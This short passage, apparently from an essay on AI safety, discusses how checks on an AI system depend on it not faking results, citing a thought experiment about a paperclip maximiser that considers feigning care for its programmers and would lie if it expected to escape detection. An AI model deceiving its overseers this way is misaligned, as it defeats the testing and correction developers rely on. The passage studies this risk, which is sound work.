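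All these checks depend on the system not faking the results. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser with roughly human-level intelligence that considers pretending to care about its programmers. It decides to actually change its goal only because it thinks they would probably catch it lying. A smarter version might expect to get away with the lie. Developers therefore have to do most of their checking while the system is too weak to fool them, and keep testing whether that is still true.
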